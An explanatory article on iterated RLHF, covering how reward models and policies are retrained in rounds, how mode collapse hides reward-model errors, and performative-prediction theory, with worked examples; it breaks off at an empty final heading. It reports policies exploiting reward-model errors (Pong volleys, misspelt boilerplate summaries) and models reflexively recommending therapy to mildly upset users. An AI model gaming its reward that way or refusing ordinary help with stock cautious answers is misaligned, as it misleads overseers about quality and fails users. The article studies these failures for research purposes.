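# Mode collapse and self-consistency between a reward model and its policy

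## How a reward model and a policy are trained in alternating rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use those comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, to score any response. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The language model is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and generating a response means sampling from that distribution.

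The reward model scores responses in place of people, who are too slow to score every response generated in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, describes training runs of two million episodes, each with a response to score, which is more than any team of labellers could handle. But the reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble the ones people compared, and training the policy changes its responses. In *iterated RLHF*, developers therefore sample from the newly trained policy, collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model, retrain the policy, and repeat.

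After enough rounds, the two models may stop changing. This can happen because the policy has become good, or because its responses have become so alike that comparing them no longer exposes the reward model's errors. These two outcomes can be hard to tell apart using only information from the training loop.

### One round, step by step

The first round usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, which is a language model trained on example answers written by people. Developers keep a frozen copy of it as the *reference policy*. They sample two responses to each prompt in a set and ask people which is better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this procedure as an algorithm in which both responses in round k come from the policy from round k−1, so the new labels always cover what the policy currently tends to write.

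For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on that project, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. With that much disagreement, no reward model could predict every label, so it is fairer to judge a reward model's fit against the best possible predictions on the same pairs.

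The labels then go into the reward model. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(y) is the score of response y to a given prompt, then

P(y0 preferred to y1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y1) − r(y0)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to minimise its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the response people chose. A reward model that assigns 50% to each response in every pair has a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the responses people chose.

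The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every response's score would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets it at the average score of human-written summaries. The drawback is that when both responses in a pair have a feature to the same degree, whatever the reward model adds or subtracts for that feature cancels out, and the label gives no information about whether that amount was right.

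The last step trains the policy. The reward model stays fixed while the policy generates responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of the ones that score well. With nothing to hold it back the policy would go wherever the scores lead, so the objective puts a price on distance from the reference policy. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

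E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from π, and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The coefficient β scales the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their final policies, so a response that training had made a hundred times more probable lost about 0.23 points of reward (0.05 × ln 100).

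They include this *KL penalty* for two reasons. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Both goals become harder to meet over the course of a single round.

### Why developers repeat the round

The reward model learns from the old policy's responses and then has to score the new policy's. This problem predates the work on language models. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an Atari experiment that used human comparisons only from the beginning of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward predictor had captured only part of the game's reward, and the agent settled into a style of play where the missing part mattered. The paper concludes that people have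 to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model under different KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the labellers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward-model scores went with summaries that the labellers liked less. Under the heaviest optimisation, summaries of unrelated Reddit posts shared the same misspelt boilerplate, including the phrases "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp".

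The obvious remedy is to label the new responses too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a schedule that retrains the reward model 19 times during a run, and reports that fresh data was important for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks. In the 2020 summarisation work, the team sent labellers large batches and retrained on all the labels collected so far. The InstructGPT recipe also allows the reward-model and policy steps to alternate indefinitely.

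In practice, the alternation was less strict than the diagrams show. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised policies, and only some came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues admit they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats the InstructGPT recipe as the foundation of modern recipes, which have more stages and more data.

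Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran a more deliberate version of the loop in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of data there. So roughly every week, they collected crowdworkers' comparisons of responses from their best current policy, mixed these with the old comparisons, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. In a controlled test of whether this helped, they trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. They trained another using a dataset of the same size, split evenly between early responses, responses that an early reward model had ranked best of several, and responses from the repeatedly retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy,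 which is decent evidence that new comparisons are more useful than an equal number of older ones.

Later work follows the same reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) adds a retraining step on the policy's own outputs because they drift away from the original preference data, and tend to get longer, for example. In their survey *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the repeated procedure as effective but inherently expensive and slow. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) avoid the expense of human labellers by using a preference model built from public datasets instead. This makes the loop affordable for open-source projects, but more rounds will not correct an error that the preference model also makes.

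### Mode collapse and the claim to be judged

In all these schemes, the policy generates much of the data used to correct it, and that data can lose variety. *Mode collapse* occurs when a policy concentrates its probability on a few responses or one style. *Entropy* measures how spread out the probability is, so it is low when outputs are narrow. It is the average negative log-probability of a sampled response, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

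If a policy has eight ways of opening an answer and uses each equally often, the entropy of its openings is log 8, or about 2.1 nats. If, after training, it opens 99% of its answers with "Great question!" and divides the remaining 1% among the other seven, the entropy falls below 0.1 nats. There are too many possible whole responses to list, so their entropy has to be estimated from samples. Low entropy is a concern when good responses to a prompt could differ a great deal, but not when the prompt has one right answer, as an arithmetic question does.

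At an earlier stage of Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who had expressed the slightest displeasure. They traced this to excessive optimisation for harmlessness. Stock cautious answers score well on harmlessness and are easy to learn. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two responses, which teaches a model what to avoid but very little about what a thoughtful answer looks like. Even their later policies were narrower than ordinary language models, though nobody had asked for this. They were less than a tenth as likely to complete a phrase such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

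The therapy habit can survive repeated rounds of training. If both responses in a pair recommend a therapist, the crowdworker picks the better-written one. The reward model learns something about writing from that choice, but not whether the recommendation was appropriate, because any bonus for it raises both scores equally and cancels in the comparison. A retrained reward model could therefore fit such pairs as well as possible and still overrate the habit, and the next policy would keep it. Once further rounds leave both models practically unchanged, the two are *self-consistent*. The reward model may even be *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, but neither property implies that the policy's answers are good.

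A reward model may fit its policy's outputs well round after round because those outputs have narrowed. Bai and colleagues observe that RLHF tends to lower the policy's entropy, which would limit the diversity of the data the training loop collects. They tried to counter this by giving crowdworkers policies from several rounds and several points in training at the same time. Wolf and colleagues mention that if each round continues from the previous round's policy, entropy may fall so far that later rounds have nothing left to optimise.

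This failure differs from the one on Pong, where the policy exploited an error that fresh labels could expose. When a policy finds responses that score far too high, and people then compare those responses with better ones, the new labels contradict the reward model. The reward model's loss on those labels jumps, retraining lowers the scores, and the policy moves to other responses. This loop is noisy but self-correcting. Wolf and colleagues simulated four such rounds, using the score from a larger, fixed reward model (the *gold reward*) in place of human judgments. Under their best settings, the gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold reward narrowed over the rounds. In a collapsed loop, the loss does not jump because the reward model never receives labels that contradict it.

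One failure can turn into the other, though, and the misspelt summaries suggest how. They were both absurd and uniform. When a labeller compares one of them with a human-written summary, the labeller will reject it, and that label corrects the reward model. But if both summaries in a pair are misspelt, the labeller can only pick the less bad one, and the boilerplate they share goes uncorrected. The correction therefore depends heavily on which responses are paired. The data behind Stiennon and colleagues' final reward model include 4,037 pairs in which both summaries came from one policy, 19 nats of KL divergence away from its starting point, and 640 in which that policy's summary was compared with a summary from another source. Of these labels, only those on the 640 pairs could provide information about traits common to all of that policy's summaries.

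There is some evidence that a loop can run for a while without going quiet in this way. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues predicted 74% of held-out choices between early responses, 70% between the best-of-several responses and 67% between responses from the retrained policies. They interpret the decline as a sign that the responses had improved and the differences had become subtler, and the crowdworkers' preference for the retrained policies supports this. The accuracy figures alone would not support it, because near-duplicates are also hard to tell apart. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when comparing two varied samples from a single trained policy, against about 80% when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human-written one. A reward model can therefore have low accuracy even when it fits its pairs well. The *excess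 loss*, which is the reward model's loss minus the lowest loss possible on the same pairs, is a better quantity to watch, and it would be close to zero in the therapy example.

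## What a stable reward model shows about the policy

If a reward model influenced the data it was trained on, it may still have more to learn even when it has almost no excess loss and retraining leaves it unchanged.

Other predictive models have this problem too. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call predictions that influence their own outcomes *performative*. They distinguish two easily confused properties. A model can have the lowest loss of any model on the data its own use produces. Or its loss on that data can be lower than the loss any other model would have on the data produced by using that other model.

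### Stable and optimal reward models

Let φ stand for the reward model's parameters. The policy trained against this reward model supplies the next labelled pairs, so their distribution depends on φ. Call it D(φ). The function D is the *distribution map*. If ℓ(z; φ) is the loss on a labelled pair z, the *performative risk* is the reward model's average loss on the data it gives rise to:

PR(φ) = E_{z ~ D(φ)} [ℓ(z; φ)]

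The parameters appear twice in this formula, because they determine both the data and the predictions. In ordinary supervised learning they determine only the predictions. A performatively optimal reward model has the lowest performative risk:

φ_PO = argmin_φ E_{z ~ D(φ)} [ℓ(z; φ)]

For a performatively stable reward model, the data stay fixed while the alternatives vary:

φ_PS = argmin_φ E_{z ~ D(φ_PS)} [ℓ(z; φ)]

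Perdomo and colleagues' name for retraining to the best fit each time is *repeated risk minimisation*. Each round fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

φ_{t+1} = argmin_φ E_{z ~ D(φ_t)} [ℓ(z; φ)]

A stable model is one that this procedure returns unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εφX, and the model predicts 1/2 + φX. The parameter μ is the strength of the feature's own connection to the coin, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The loss is the squared error. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and φ starts at zero, repeated retraining moves φ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the model predicts heads with 75% probability when X is +1, and the coin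 lands heads 75% of the time.

The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. With that value the model predicts 83% when the true figure is about 77%. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction pushes the coin towards certainty, which makes the coin easier to predict.

Developers can check stability by retraining the reward model once on the current policy's pairs and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), notes that this requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would produce. The survey also states that in general neither property implies the other.

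### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

- The loss is *strongly convex* with constant γ. It curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, so there is a single best fit and moving away from it always has a cost.
- The loss is *jointly smooth* with constant L. Its gradient changes by at most L times any change in the parameters or the data.
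- The distribution map is *ε-sensitive*. Changing the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. The distance between datasets here is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

Now take two loops that start from different reward models, φ and φ′, and retrain each once to get G(φ) and G(φ′). Then

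‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εL/γ) · ‖φ − φ′‖

The sensitivity ε limits how far the two datasets can differ, L limits how strongly that difference affects the fit, and a larger curvature γ reduces the effect. Each round multiplies the distance between the two loops by at most εL/γ, which is less than one when ε is below γ/L. Both loops then converge to the only stable point. With a factor of one half, ten rounds would reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

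Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their simplest example, which breaks the third condition, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. This example has no stable point, and the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever because each retraining fits the last outcome perfectly, which reverses the next one.

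A second theorem limits how far a stable point can be from an optimal one:

‖φ_PO − φ_PS‖ ≤ 2 L_z ε / γ

Here L_z is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as the data change. When the data respond only weakly to the model, a stable model is close to the optimal one. But the bound is useful only if the right-hand side is small compared with the range of possible parameters.

### Retraining that converges to the highest risk

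Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where that bound is useless. All the data sit at a single point, z = εφ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; φ) = −Lφz + (γ/2)φ²

(They allow φ to be a vector, but a single number is enough to see what happens.) Substituting z = εφ gives the performative risk:

PR(φ) = (γ/2 − εL)φ²

Each round of retraining holds z at εφ_t and minimises the loss over φ, which gives φ_{t+1} = (εL/γ)φ_t. If ε is below γ/L, φ shrinks every round and converges to zero, the unique stable point. If ε is between γ/(2L) and γ/L, the bracket in the performative risk is also negative, so the risk is highest at zero and retraining converges to the worst model.

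With γ and L both equal to 1, ε equal to 0.75, and φ restricted to values between −1 and 1, a loop that starts at φ = 1 goes as follows:

| Round | φ | Loss on the data used for retraining | Loss on the data that φ then produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | – | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.750 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.089 | −0.044 |

In the first round, retraining lowers the loss from −0.250 to −0.281, but the data then change in response and the loss rises to −0.141. In every later round, retraining again lowers the loss slightly on the current data, and the change in the data then raises it by more. The loop started at an optimum and moves steadily away from it, even though each retraining works as it should. The bound on the distance between the stable and optimal points is 1.5 here, but φ is never more than 1 away from zero, so the bound rules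 nothing out. If φ could take larger values, the gap in risk would grow without limit.

The example is artificial. Its loss does not measure prediction error, and nobody would train a reward model on it. It shows that convergence alone cannot establish low risk, but it does not show that real loops tend to converge to bad points. Miller and colleagues also find that below γ/(2L), and under a further condition on how the data shift, the performative risk is convex, which makes the optimum much easier to find. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose views go unchallenged there but may be unreasonable elsewhere.

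### Whether iterated RLHF meets the conditions

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to iterated RLHF. They define D(φ) as the distribution of prompts and responses from the policy optimised for reward model φ. (Defining D(φ) over labelled pairs, as above, is more exact because the reward model learns from comparisons.) They do not expect the convergence theorem to apply. A small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO produces, so the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive.

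For the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective, raising one response's score by d multiplies its odds against any other response by exp(d/β). Wolf and colleagues use a β of 0.0001. If two responses start out equally likely and retraining raises the score of one by 0.001, its odds become about 22,000 to 1. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the same change would raise the odds by 2%. These figures are only a rough guide, because reward scales differ between projects and PPO stops well short of the exact maximum. The effect on the data also depends on how much the text changes, so a switch between two paraphrases has much less effect than a switch from answering to refusing.

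Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, reaches the same conclusion from the general theory of reinforcement learning. When the reward changes slightly, the best achievable total reward changes only slightly, but the actions that achieve it can change abruptly if several were nearly tied. Near-ties are common in language because a question usually has many acceptable answers. Xu proves that an entropy bonus removes the jumps, but it also makes the policy more random and loses some reward.

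Strong convexity is just as doubtful. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, point out that it fails for most modern models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. They prove convergence under different conditions, and later extended the theorem to fix inaccuracies in the conference version. The loss has to be strongly convex in the model's *predictions*, which is a milder condition. But the data have to respond smoothly to those predictions under a stricter measure of distance, the χ² divergence, which divides each squared change in probability by the old probability. Raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 alone adds about 249 to the divergence, so a policy that switches abruptly to a previously rare style would violate this condition as well.

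Even a very simple reward model can lack the necessary curvature. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of features, one of which is whether the response recommends seeing a therapist, as in the earlier example. If the policy always recommends it, that feature's weight cancels in every pair, so the loss is flat in that direction. Any weight high enough to keep the policy recommending therapists then gives a stable reward model, even if the weight is far too high. There is now a range of stable points instead of the theorem's single one, and the developers cannot tell from the labels where in that range their reward model is.

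Penalising large weights would restore the curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest such a penalty for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. But the penalty would then determine the weight on the therapist feature, and the labels would provide no evidence about whether that weight is right.

The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. This holds if developers restart every policy from the same supervised model and train each reward model only on the latest comparisons. If they continue from the last policy instead, the data also depend on the loop's history, and if they keep old comparisons, the procedure is no longer the repeated risk minimisation that the theorem covers. A loop may still settle in these cases, but the theorem does not explain why.

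### From low prediction error to good responses

Wolf and colleagues infer that a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, which is partly right. A stable reward model has been trained on the kind of responses its policy produces, so the policy is no longer exploiting scores for responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

But the reward model is only the best fit to the pairs that people labelled. If no setting of its parameters can reproduce the labellers' choices, the fit may still be poor, and its excess loss will stay above zero. It may also fit perfectly but be wrong about something that never varied within a pair, as in the therapist example. Some other reward model may also have a lower performative risk, as in the coin example, so stability is weaker than optimality even when only prediction error matters.

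A second gap, which matters more for judging the policy, is that performative risk measures how well the reward model predicts labels, not how good the responses are. Suppose one policy answers medical questions correctly, with some answers clearer than others. Another policy's answers vary in clarity to the same degree, but every answer to a given question contains the same false statement about dosage. If labellers do not reject both answers outright, they choose the clearer one in each pair. A reward model that has learned to score clarity predicts these choices equally well for both policies, so a developer could not tell from its loss which policy gives dangerous advice.

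This problem also applies to a performatively optimal reward model. Such a model has the lowest loss when each reward model is evaluated on data from its own policy, but its loss can be the lowest because its policy's responses are easy to compare. They may be easy to compare because they cover a narrow range, or because the bad ones are obviously bad.

Still, a good outcome would also be stable. The reward model affects which responses people see, but not which of two given responses they prefer. If some setting of φ reproduces their choice probabilities exactly, it is a best fit to every possible set of pairs, so it is stable whatever policy it leads to. A stable loop may have reached this reward model, or one that agrees with it only on the pairs its policy produces.

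### Retraining does not look for easy data

In the coin example, the optimal model lowered its loss by making the coin more predictable. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a content recommender, which can improve its results by predicting its users better or by changing them to make them easier to predict. Ordinary retraining gives a reward model no way to do the second, although a collapsed loop might raise that suspicion.

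The difference is clearest in work on forecasters. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster whose published probabilities affect the outcome. The forecaster is scored with *proper scoring rules*, which reward honest forecasts as long as the forecasts don't influence events. In one example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts would be accurate if published: a 10%, 60% or 90% probability of a run.

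Suppose the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its expected score is about −0.33 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and −0.67 for the 60% forecast. A forecaster choosing among these three to maximise its score will avoid 60%, because that leaves the outcome more uncertain. It will be indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that probably fails. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster free to publish any number will usually not choose a self-fulfilling forecast. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

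Repeated retraining, by contrast, treats the current probability of a run as fixed in each round and moves the forecast to match it. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The starting point, not the score, determines which self-fulfilling forecast the process reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could make such a system safer, since it does not steer events towards the outcomes it predicts best.

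A reward model in iterated RLHF learns in this second way. Its labelled pairs stay fixed while developers train it, and the training does not reward it for the effect its scores will have on the next policy. If the policy's outputs become narrow, the cause is the policy's training, which rewards high scores. That training also does not account for how the policy's responses will shape the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can therefore reinforce the errors that the policy exploits.

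A loop can arrive at easy data without any incentive to do so, but developers can add that incentive unintentionally. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* warns that an incentive with no effect under one training regime may take effect under another. Suppose a team runs ten loops with different settings and keeps the one whose reward model best predicts choices between its own policy's responses. The team is then selecting for low performative risk, and a loop could win just because its outputs are narrow. Testing all ten reward models on the same varied set of pairs would remove this advantage.

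## Why narrow outputs make preferences easy to predict

Training a policy for high scores is often enough to narrow its outputs. Even a badly wrong reward model then makes almost no avoidable errors on pairs of those outputs.

### How reward training narrows a policy

Without the KL penalty, the policy's objective on a prompt is the expected reward, which is the average of the responses' scores weighted by how often the policy gives each response. Moving probability from any lower-scoring response to the top-scoring one raises this average. The best policy therefore gives the top-scoring response every time, even if the second-best response scores only 0.01 points lower.

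*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models for variety, illustrates the narrowness with the request "Name a shade of blue". In 100 responses, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades. It named 40 after further training that rewarded good responses for differing from one another, with prompts that assigned it different numbered roles.

If several responses tie for the top score, any mixture of them has the same expected reward, so the objective allows a varied policy. Training may still narrow the policy, because policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO make well-rewarded samples more probable, which lowers the probability of responses that were not sampled.

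Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyse this in a simplified setting with a fixed list of actions, where several actions earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0. They prove that if the policy is trained with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, using small steps and no KL penalty, it will with probability 1 end up concentrated on just one of the equally good actions.

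Suppose there are two good actions, each starting at 50%, and the step size is 0.2. Sampling the first action raises its probability to 55%. Sampling it again raises it to 59%, while sampling the second action instead lowers the first to 49.5%. On average, the log-odds don't change in this second step, so nothing pulls the policy back towards an even split, and chance gains can accumulate. Once one action dominates, the algorithm rarely samples and reinforces the other. The bad action adds to the imbalance while it lasts, because the good actions that are already more probable gain more from its decline.

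The proof is weaker than the theorem's wording suggests, because it requires the odds against the leading action to shrink on average at every step. In the two-action case they grow slightly, from 0.819 to an average of 0.835 after the second step, so a policy might still recover from near-collapse. Dang and colleagues also claim the result for GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of a group. But GRPO makes no update when the whole group earns the same reward, which usually happens once the bad action is rare.

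*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result that avoids the first difficulty. Its models look for paths between nodes of a graph and earn a reward for any valid path. Once a model has stopped making errors, each further update without a KL penalty brings it, on average, no closer to an even spread over the correct next steps.

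Their experiment is consistent with this. They trained a one-layer network on a graph of 100 nodes until it always found a valid path between the training pairs. With further training, its paths kept getting less varied, until 100 samples for a given pair of nodes contained only one path. Accuracy on new pairs also got worse. The network is tiny, but the mechanism does not depend on anything specific to graphs.

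A KL penalty pulls responses with tied scores back towards their proportions in the reference policy, but it helps much less when the reward model gives responses different scores.

### Labellers' preference for familiar text

The labels can also favour a narrow policy. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labellers bring this tendency to their comparisons, and call it *typicality bias*. They write the reward as

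r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The log-probability of the text under a pretrained model is a proxy for how typical the text is. The noise term ε(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between them.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response was usually rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Raising a response's relative typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points, or from roughly 41%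 to 59%.

This is a moderate effect, and some of it may not be bias. One of two equally correct responses can be clearer, and clear writing may also be more probable under a pretrained model. In a broader check of four preference datasets with five pretrained models, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred response was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. They did not control for correctness, and one of the datasets used labels from GPT-4, so that dataset is weak evidence of what human readers prefer.

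If the bias is real, reward training amplifies it. Zhang and colleagues substitute their reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and get

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful responses, the trained policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose γ is 2, and the reference policy gives three such responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The trained policy then gives them about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time.

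The measured α cannot be used directly in this formula, because the regressions used the average log-probability *per token* (a token is a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057, so at a β of 0.1 the exponent is about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Even an exponent this small can matter, because whole responses often differ by many nats. If a response is ten nats more probable than an equally useful rival, its odds over that rival grow by an extra factor of about 1.8. The data therefore support typicality bias as one cause of narrowing, but they do not show how much of it the bias explains.

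A better reward model would not remove this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve it, and that the problem persists as the preference data grow. Excess loss cannot reveal the bias either, because it is measured against the labellers' own choices. Not every fine-tuned model is narrow, however. In the same paper's experiments, supervised fine-tuning left some models more varied than their target data and others less varied.

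### A prompt with three responses

A small example shows what happens to the reward model's errors. Suppose a user has quarrelled with a flatmate and asks what to do. The policy has three possible responses: A recommends a therapist, B suggests a way to start a conversation with the flatmate, and C changes the subject. Their true utilities are 1, 3 and 0. Labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these utilities, so they prefer B to A 88% of the time.

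The reward model has no labels for this prompt. It learned from other prompts, many of them about serious distress, where labellers rightly preferred a referral. It therefore scores the responses 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each of them a third of the time, so typicality bias plays no part. With β at 0.1, the exact solution makes each response's probability proportional to exp(score/0.1):

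| Response | True utility | Score | Reference probability | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: see a therapist | 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.99995 |
| B: talk to the flatmate | 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.000045 |
| C: change the subject | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.000000002 |

The entropy falls from 1.10 nats to about 0.0005. The average score rises from 1.0 to 2.0, so the training has gone well by the reward model's measure. But the average true utility falls from 1.33 to 1.0, which is worse than the policy would have done by picking one of the three at random.

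Now the developers collect 1,000 new pairs. If they sampled from the reference policy, about 222 pairs would compare A with B, and the labels would soon contradict the reward model. With the trained policy, the expected number is 0.09, so they have about a 9% chance of getting even one such pair. Almost all the pairs compare A with itself.

For a single pair, the excess loss is

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

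where p is the probability that labellers choose the first response and q is the reward model's prediction. For A against B, p is 0.12 and q is 0.73, which gives 0.83 nats. The figures for A against C and B against C are 0.08 and 0.17, and for two identical responses the excess loss is zero.

Averaged over pairs from the reference policy, that comes to about 0.24 nats. Averaged over the trained policy's own pairs, it is about 0.00008 nats, roughly three thousand times lower. The reward model has not changed, but the trained policy has stopped producing the pairs that would show the reward model's error.

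The same arithmetic applies to longer lists of responses. If a policy gives one response with probability 1 − δ, at most a fraction 2δ of its pairs contain any other response. The excess loss is then at most 2δ times its value on the worst pair. This bound approaches zero as δ shrinks, however badly the reward model ranks the other responses.

### What "easy" means

Here, a pair is easy for a reward model when the model's excess loss on it is close to zero, even if the label is impossible to guess. If a labeller has to choose between two copies of A, the choice is a coin toss, so any reward model will be right half the time and have a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. No reward model could do better on that pair, so the excess loss is zero.

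Accuracy, log loss and excess loss can therefore give very different impressions of the same collapse. The table compares four cases. In the second, the scores equal the true utilities. In the last, the trained policy always recommends a therapist, but half its responses are short and half are long. Labellers prefer the short responses as strongly as a three-point lead implies, and the reward model has learned this preference.

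| Pairs and reward model | Accuracy | Log loss | Lowest possible loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's pairs, wrong scores | 57% | 0.724 | 0.484 | 0.240 |
| Reference policy's pairs, correct scores | 74% | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0 |
| Collapsed policy's pairs, wrong scores | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.00008 |
| Collapsed policy's pairs, two lengths | 73% | 0.442 | 0.442 | below 0.0001 |

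A developer who watched only the log loss would see it fall slightly as the policy collapsed, from 0.724 to 0.693, and might conclude that little had changed. If the reward model had started with the correct scores, a collapse would have raised the log loss from 0.484 to 0.693, making the pairs look harder to predict. Excess loss gives the opposite ranking, and by that measure the collapsed policy's reward model looks almost as good as one with the correct scores.

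Accuracy is no more reliable. It drops to chance when the responses are identical, which might prompt someone to read them. But in the two-length case, a reward model that has learned only one crude preference reaches 73% accuracy, almost the same as the correct reward model on varied responses.

An exact maximiser would not produce the two-length case. At a β of 0.1, a three-point lead would eliminate the long form as thoroughly as it did C. The case arises when policy training stops short of the maximum, as PPO does, or when responses vary in some way that training has not controlled.

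Ratings of single responses behave differently from comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues first develop their theory for a reward model that predicts each response's utility and minimises squared error. On a collapsed policy's outputs, such a model can achieve low error by predicting a constant. In the example, a reward model that scored every response 1 would have an average squared error of about 0.0002, even though its score for B would be off by two points.

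Ratings would still have helped by showing that A, which the policy gives too often, is worth 1 and not 2. If retraining lowered A's score to 1 and left B's score at 1, the next policy would give A and B equally often, and raters would soon discover how good B is. If B's score had been 0.5, A would still have scored higher, and the policy would have given B less than 1% of the time. Ratings cannot correct a score that is too low when the policy hardly ever gives that response.

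### What the example depends on

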